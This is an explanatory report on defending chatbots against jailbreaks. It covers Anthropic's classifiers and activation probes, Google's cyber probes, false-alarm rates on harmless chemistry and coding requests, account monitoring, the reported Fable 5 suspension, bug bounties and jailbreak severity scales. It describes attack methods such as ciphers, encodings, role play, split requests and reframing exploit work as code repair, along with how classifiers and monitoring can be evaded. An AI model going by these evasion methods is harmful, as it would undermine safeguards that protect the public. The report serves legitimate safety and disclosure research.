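These disguises often make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of graduate-level science questions correctly. Under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the reply, its accuracy fell to 49% and 32.3%. Those are relative losses of 34% and 56%, calculated with the jailbreak tax formula. The difference between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

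### How Anthropic trained its classifiers

Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in ordinary language. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden. They had a version of Claude without refusal training write requests on all these topics and answers to them.

The researchers then used language models to translate and reword the examples, and programs to insert them into known kinds of jailbreak, sometimes several at once. Each example kept its original label, so the classifiers learned that a harmful request is still harmful in another form. This method trains the classifiers, instead of the chatbot, on disguised requests. In their tests, classifiers trained with more kinds of transformation generally caught more jailbreaks.

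The permitted topics were just as important. When the researchers left out the harmless examples written from the constitution, the classifiers caught far fewer jailbreaks. A classifier that is bad at recognising harmless requests needs a more lenient threshold to avoid blocking too many ordinary users, and this lets more attacks through.

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all ten test questions. About 183 took an active part and spent more than 3,000 hours in total. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

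Simon Willison objected on his blog that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show a worrying gap. In nine of the reports, testers got answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard. The researchers reply that many of these answers were less useful than their grades suggest, because the testers had reworded the questions until they were almost harmless or had prompted very long replies that gained marks through their length.

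The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai website, too much for a commercial product. Refusing that often makes a system harder to jailbreak.

To find out what each part contributed, the researchers took a random tenth of the testers' prompts and sent them to systems with different safeguards:

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
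| Refusal training only | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the model with no safeguards had a low rate, probably because the testers had altered the questions so much. The input classifier made the largest difference, although testers tried encodings, role play and many other methods against it. The output classifier then stopped three-quarters of what remained.

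The researchers then built a more practical version from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and limited it to chemical weapons. They tested it with automatically generated jailbreaks that used ciphers, translations and other disguises, including some that were not in the training data. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's announcement of the research, puts the success rate at 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The researchers had excluded any jailbreak that failed on a model without refusal training, so the 86% is the rate for selected strong attacks, not for the average prompt on a forum.

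This version increased computing costs by 23.7%. It also refused 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that Anthropic notes was not statistically significant.

### The public test

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to break a version of the system. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats over an estimated 3,700 hours.

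Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. The winning methods included ciphers and encodings that got past the output classifier, role play, and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones. Formatting tricks therefore still worked in 2025 against classifiers trained on transformed text, though skilled people needed days of effort to succeed.

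The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in real use it could retrain them on each new attack.

### Reading the request and reply together

To handle code words, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate checks with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the request. If the user has defined "the turnip", the classifier can use that definition to interpret "The turnip did it". It can also detect a scattered question once the chatbot starts assembling the parts.

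The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the older pair because a larger model now had to read every reply. The researchers reduced the compute needed by adding a lightweight first check, which reads all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to the exchange classifier for a decision. The first check can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

In the final system, the first check is a probe, a simple formula that uses the chatbot's own activations. For each token it calculates:

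score = σ(**w** · **a** + *b*)

Here **a** is the list of activations, **w** is a list of weights learned from examples of harmful and harmless conversations, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. In training, the researchers averaged the result over 16 tokens before applying σ, so that a single odd word would not trigger the probe. The chatbot computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion.

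A probe may also work well on disguised text that a separate classifier can't read, as the earlier experiment with five rare ciphers suggests. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, and that the two together caught more jailbreaks than either alone. However, their main results don't separate encodings from other attacks.

The final probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The researchers paid people to attack four systems and compared the results. They counted a flaw as serious if one attack got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

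| System | Computing cost, older pair = 100 | Serious flaws found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The saving in computing cost is large and well supported. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 classifiers.

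The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker. At the older pair's rate, testers would have found three or four serious flaws in 198,000 attempts on the final system, and they found one. A system no harder to break would do this well by chance about one time in nine. The systems also guarded different versions of Claude. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. But experts outside the programme, using automated tools and a great deal of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence.

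Anthropic also says that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, comparing the 2025 figure of 0.38% with the new 0.05%. But the first figure is the increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, while the second is the share of all requests that the new system would have refused during a month-long trial. In Cunningham and colleagues' own measurement, an older pair of classifiers refused 0.073% of traffic, so the new system's rate is about a third lower. Some of the refused requests may also have been harmful, and so correctly refused.

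### Google's probes

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for a different danger, using probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. False alarms are hard to avoid here because people who defend computers ask many of the same questions as people who attack them.

The probe scores only the user's messages. The system allows a message that scores below a lower threshold, flags one that scores above a higher threshold, and sends anything in between to a Gemini model for a decision. One combination of probe and Gemini model made slightly fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google now uses probes like these in its public Gemini products.

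Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short messages did badly on long ones until the researchers changed the design. More seriously, their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Because the probe isn't applied to replies, it also can't catch a request that becomes recognisable only when the chatbot starts to answer.

### The cost of false alarms

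Almost all messages a chatbot receives are harmless, so even a small false-alarm rate affects many people. The table below shows what happens to one million harmless requests at the two false-alarm rates Anthropic compares. For illustration, the table also assumes that 100 harmful requests arrive alongside them and that the classifier catches 95 at either rate.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked | Share of all blocks that were correct |
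|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 95 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 95 | 16% |

The lower rate prevents 3,300 refusals of harmless requests, but five out of six blocked requests are still harmless. The older pair of classifiers would block 730 harmless requests at the 0.073% rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, so the like-for-like reduction is 230.

False alarms are also more common on specialist questions. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifiers on harmless chemistry questions from two standard exams. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the easier questions and 26% of the graduate-level ones. On 1,000 real chemistry conversations, Claude refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. A rate that looks tiny across all users can therefore be a regular nuisance for chemists. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the smaller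 ones weren't good enough at chemistry.

A detector may raise more false alarms with real users than in laboratory tests. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied four detectors that use a model's activations or other internal signals. They set each detector to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a curated collection, then tested it on harmless messages from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 12% and 27% of those messages, depending on the chatbot. For every million harmless messages, that is 116,000 to 272,000 false alarms instead of the expected 50,000.

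Setting the threshold on real users' messages brought the false-alarm rate closer to the target, but some detectors then missed most attacks of certain kinds while still scoring well on average. A developer who cares about encodings therefore has to test them separately. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that a routine chatbot update can also change a probe's false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, even when the probe still ranks harmful messages above harmless ones about as well as before.

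### Watching accounts

Every defence described so far checks one conversation at a time, but finding a jailbreak usually takes many attempts. Account monitoring looks for those repeated attempts. The system counts how often a classifier blocks each user, and once the count passes a limit, a member of staff or another program reviews the account. The company can then warn or ban the user, or retrain its classifiers on any jailbreaks the user found.

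Suppose a classifier has a 95% chance of blocking each of an attacker's attempts. The attacker will trigger 19 blocks, on average, before the first success. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of ordinary requests, an ordinary user will trigger an average of one block per 2,000 requests. The two should be easy to tell apart however the attacker disguises the requests, because the monitoring depends on the number of blocks, not the meaning of the messages.

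Monitoring users for repeated blocks fails if the classifier can't decode the disguised text, because there are then no blocks to count. Attackers can also evade monitoring by spreading attempts over several accounts, or by copying a working jailbreak and succeeding on the first try. Public evidence on how well monitoring works is scarce. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic said only that it could look for users who repeatedly set off its classifiers and investigate them.

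Counting blocks can also flag the wrong people. At the 3.4% rate that Sharma and colleagues measured for chemistry conversations, a chemistry student would trigger 34 blocks in 1,000 conversations, more than the attacker in the example. A company can't tell the two apart by the count alone, so someone has to read the conversations, which takes staff time and reduces the student's privacy.

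## Who should be told about a workaround, and what should be published?

Developers find some workarounds by testing their own models and monitoring accounts, but outsiders find many others. Someone who discovers that a chatbot answers "Who did it?" in Morse code can report this to the developer and wait for a patch. They can also publish the idea without a working prompt, publish everything, or tell nobody. Researchers often report a jailbreak privately first and publish later.

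For most formatting tricks, the best course is probably to tell every affected developer, give them a fixed period to patch the problem, and then publish the method and measurements without ready-made harmful prompts. But this works only if someone at each developer reads the report, and researchers can't count on that.

### What researchers have done

In 2023, Wei and colleagues told OpenAI and Anthropic about their findings and left the prompts for their strongest attacks out of the paper. Jiang and colleagues released the code for ArtPrompt. When Shen and colleagues submitted their paper, only one of the five organisations they had notified had acknowledged the message.

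Leaving out the prompts protects some methods better than others. Naming a plain encoding reveals nearly the whole method. The strongest attacks of Wei and colleagues combined several instructions, so a reader without the exact text had to rebuild and test them, though skilled people can do this. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mention research by one of them that combined simple, publicly known techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

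The best argument for publishing everything is that other people can check a paper's claims. Papers on jailbreaks often exaggerate their success rates, and nobody can correct a figure without rerunning the attack. A public method also lets researchers test other models later, as Gu and colleagues did with ArtPrompt. But published code can remove work that slows attackers down, for example by instantly producing a new ASCII-art drawing for each request.

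If the person who finds a jailbreak tells no one, they won't help it spread, which matters most when it gives access to something very dangerous and no patch exists. But the developer can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about, and the next person to find it may be less scrupulous. Total secrecy is hard to justify when the developer has a secure way to receive the report. Telling the developer but withholding the details from the public is much easier to defend.

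A private report gives the developer a chance to patch the jailbreak before people copy it. Jailbreaks have often taken weeks to spread between platforms, so even a short head start could help. But the developer may do nothing. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

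### How patching a model differs from fixing software

Computer security has an established practice for this problem, called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it, keeps it private for a limited time (typically a few months) while the company fixes it, and then publishes it. The deadline gives the company a reason to act, and customers learn from the publication why they should install the update. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at the Software Engineering Institute has received such reports, helped the affected companies agree on fixes, and then published advisories.

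Chatbots fit this arrangement less well. Customers don't have to install patches to a hosted chatbot, so they need a public warning less. A software fix can remove the faulty code, but a patch to a model usually lowers the jailbreak's success rate and may leave variants working. Details published after the patch can therefore still help someone find a variant or attack another company's model. A patch may also block harmless requests, so a developer can have good reason not to close a minor weakness completely.

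Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong remedy for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, and point out that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Peng and colleagues and Sangfor tested patches that often stopped new variants of one method but did little against different disguises, which partly supports both sides.

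A fixed deadline is still useful because it pressures the developer to patch the reported method. But the end of the waiting period is weaker evidence of safety than it is for software, which is a reason to keep withholding the most dangerous prompts afterward.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government learned of a jailbreak and ordered restrictions that took a commercial chatbot offline. The jailbreak used prompts in ordinary language rather than a formatting trick, but the case is relevant to disclosure because the government acted on a report that, by some accounts, the developer had already received and played down.

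Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for general use, with classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

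Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that the prompt was just "fix this code". The researchers had changed the task's stated purpose from testing how to attack a program to repairing it.

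Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed the issue with US officials, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Axios reports that Amazon called the administration on Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. An Amazon spokesperson said governments often ask for the company's advice on security risks and declined to give details.

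Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for the company. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

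The government was concerned that these models were more dangerous than any others. An official told Axios that no other model had passed the bar set by Mythos, and that the administration wanted to review models at that level to make sure the government's security systems were ready. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would not have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

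The concern deserves to be taken seriously because the public version of Fable 5 depends on its safeguards. Anthropic says the underlying model can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Amazon's researchers had got past the safeguards within three days. Their bypass revealed little, but officials could not easily tell whether someone would soon find a more serious one.

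Anthropic objected that nobody had shown it a harmful result. In its statement of 12 June, the company said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer can prevent all narrow jailbreaks, so a rule requiring recalls over them would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts. It said the government had so far given it only verbal evidence.

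Anthropic's later tests supported its view of what the jailbreak had revealed. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report when Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. She said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

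These tests don't fully answer the government's concern. They show that the jailbreak gave an attacker little, but the company whose product was at stake ran them, and they don't show how close the safeguards were to a worse failure. Anthropic's first statement also mentioned only that Fable 5 had identified vulnerabilities, and the later post added that it had written exploit code. Anthropic lists exploit development among the uses that Fable 5's classifiers should block, yet it described the behaviour in the Amazon report as routine defensive work. The demonstration code poses little danger because a much weaker model can write it, but the classifiers arguably missed something they were meant to catch.

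Anthropic then sent researchers and security experts to the Commerce Department to work with the US government on patches and rules. The two agreed that the government had no clear tools for assessing such an incident, according to a POLITICO report relayed by the Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение in *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*. On 26 June, the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

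It came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to the reported technique, not to variants of it. When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. Government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong.

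Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin", because a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers will usually unlock only these requests. The company said that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June was of this minor kind and that nobody had found a universal one.

The case supports telling someone besides the developer, because a developer has a reason to play down flaws in its own product. It also shows that telling officials is risky when they have no agreed way to distinguish a narrow jailbreak from a broad one. Millions of people lost access to Fable 5 over a finding that turned out to be minor. If minor findings can have such consequences, researchers may hesitate to report them and companies may be less willing to invite reports. Techzine writes that OpenAI, seemingly alarmed by the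 episode, decided to release its GPT-5.6 models in stages.

### Bug bounties and other channels

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past its Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic gives accepted applicants a set of harmful questions about biology and free access to a test version of its latest protected model. It pays more when the answers they obtain are more detailed and accurate, as judged by its own unpublished grading rules.

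Bounties give skilled people a legal reason to spend days on a problem and then tell the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's argument that, without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market instead. A bounty also shows the developer in detail how an attack works, including the failed attempts that led to it.

The main objection concerns secrecy. Participants in Anthropic's programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and may not reveal a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. The NDA for OpenAI's programme on biological and similar dangers covers all prompts, replies, findings and communications. Secrecy makes sense before a patch, and may still make sense afterwards for dangerous details. But a permanent ban on any discussion of the finding mostly protects the company's reputation,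 and it keeps the public from learning how often safeguards fail.

These NDAs can also stop researchers from warning other companies. A universal jailbreak may work on several developers' models, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the NDAs don't clearly allow a researcher to report it to a second developer. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organization what's wrong with it.

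Anthropic's bounty pays for universal jailbreaks, so most formatting tricks would earn nothing. An encoding that works only some of the time, as Base64 did on GPT-4, is a real weakness but probably doesn't meet the programme's definition of universal. The finder can still report it, because Anthropic asks people to e-mail jailbreak reports to a safety address, which is separate from its channel for software flaws. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or have no such programme.

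Google relies on feedback buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user could flag a bad reply but not describe the method that produced it. If the method was an encoding, the developer could receive a harmful answer with no explanation of what went wrong. Researchers may also face legal risk, because testing for harmful replies breaks companies' usage rules and the protections for security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

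Fear of lawsuits may lead companies to avoid these reports. Legal scholars have warned that when a developer documents a danger, the record could later help someone sue for negligence. This could explain some of the silence, but understaffed safety teams could explain it equally well, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence of a company ignoring a report to avoid liability.

After the Fable suspension, Anthropic opened a more permissive channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It doesn't pay, but anyone can submit a report without an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. This comes close to coordinated disclosure in software. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that government pressure led to this openness, since Anthropic's programme for biological dangers remains secret.

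They want NDAs to cover only harmful replies and full prompts, so that researchers can describe a finding in general terms after a patch or a deadline. They also propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on the CERT Coordination Center. It would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, and publish how long each company took to respond. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the Center's existing process. It depends on developers choosing to take part.

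The think tank CNAS (2026) would give a similar job to CAISI and the National Security Agency. The two agencies would reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, test them on models from across the industry, and authorise public disclosure. Testing variants is an advantage, and government agencies can get a company's attention more easily than a lone researcher. But researchers would need official permission to publish, and the agencies belong to the same government that can restrict a model. An independent body seems better placed to receive routine reports, provided it can alert the government to the few serious ones.

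Developers already share some information about threats through a system run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit. In June 2026, its member companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers were not members.

### A shared scale for severity

A clearinghouse needs a consistent way to decide which jailbreaks are urgent. Software security has the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Several organisations have proposed equivalents for jailbreaks:

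| Scale | What it rates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Capability gain, breadth, ease of turning it into an attack, ease of obtaining it | CJS-0 to CJS-4 |
| Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 | Capability gain, scope, ease of deployment, ease of discovery | Low to critical |
| 0DIN | Companies affected, models affected, range of subjects, quality of the answers | 0 to 10 |

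Anthropic developed its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale considers capability gain, which is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest rating, CJS-0. Otherwise, four scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. Jailbreaks at each level are several times as serious as those at the level below.

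Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

By this reasoning, the Amazon jailbreak would score zero or close to it, since weaker models could do the same work. The scale therefore favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute, because it rates what a jailbreak produced and gives little weight to what the jailbreak might reveal about the safeguards. Reviewers can partly correct for this by raising a rating if a weakness will take a long time to patch or becomes more serious in combination with others. Measuring the harm a jailbreak adds is reasonable, but an outside body should be able to challenge a developer's estimate.

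The scale also affects the choice between private and public disclosure. A jailbreak gets the maximum score for ease of obtaining if anyone can look it up, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Publishing a jailbreak before a patch can therefore raise its severity rating. An encoding would tend to score highly for breadth and ease of use, so its overall rating would depend largely on what the model can do.

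0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, takes a different approach:

score = 10 × (0.25 × *V* + 0.15 × *M* + 0.30 × *S* + 0.30 × *Q*)

Here *V* is the share of companies affected, *M* the share of models, *S* the share of test subjects on which the jailbreak works, and *Q* the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that works on models from three of five companies, seven of ten models in total, and two of three subjects, with a quality of 80%, scores 6.95. The formula has no term for capability gain, so a jailbreak that works everywhere but reveals only what a library book contains could score close to 10, while Anthropic's draft would give it zero.

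The Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* points out that it closely resembles Anthropic's draft. Anthropic is one of the Forum's founding members. The framework rates each of the four factors from zero to three and gives capability gain the most influence. A zero means that the company should deal with the jailbreak under its ordinary rules, not that the jailbreak is harmless.

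The framework covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, so it would not rate an encoded request about a biological weapon. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test it on different jailbreaks and is accepting comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises companies not to rely on the ratings before then.
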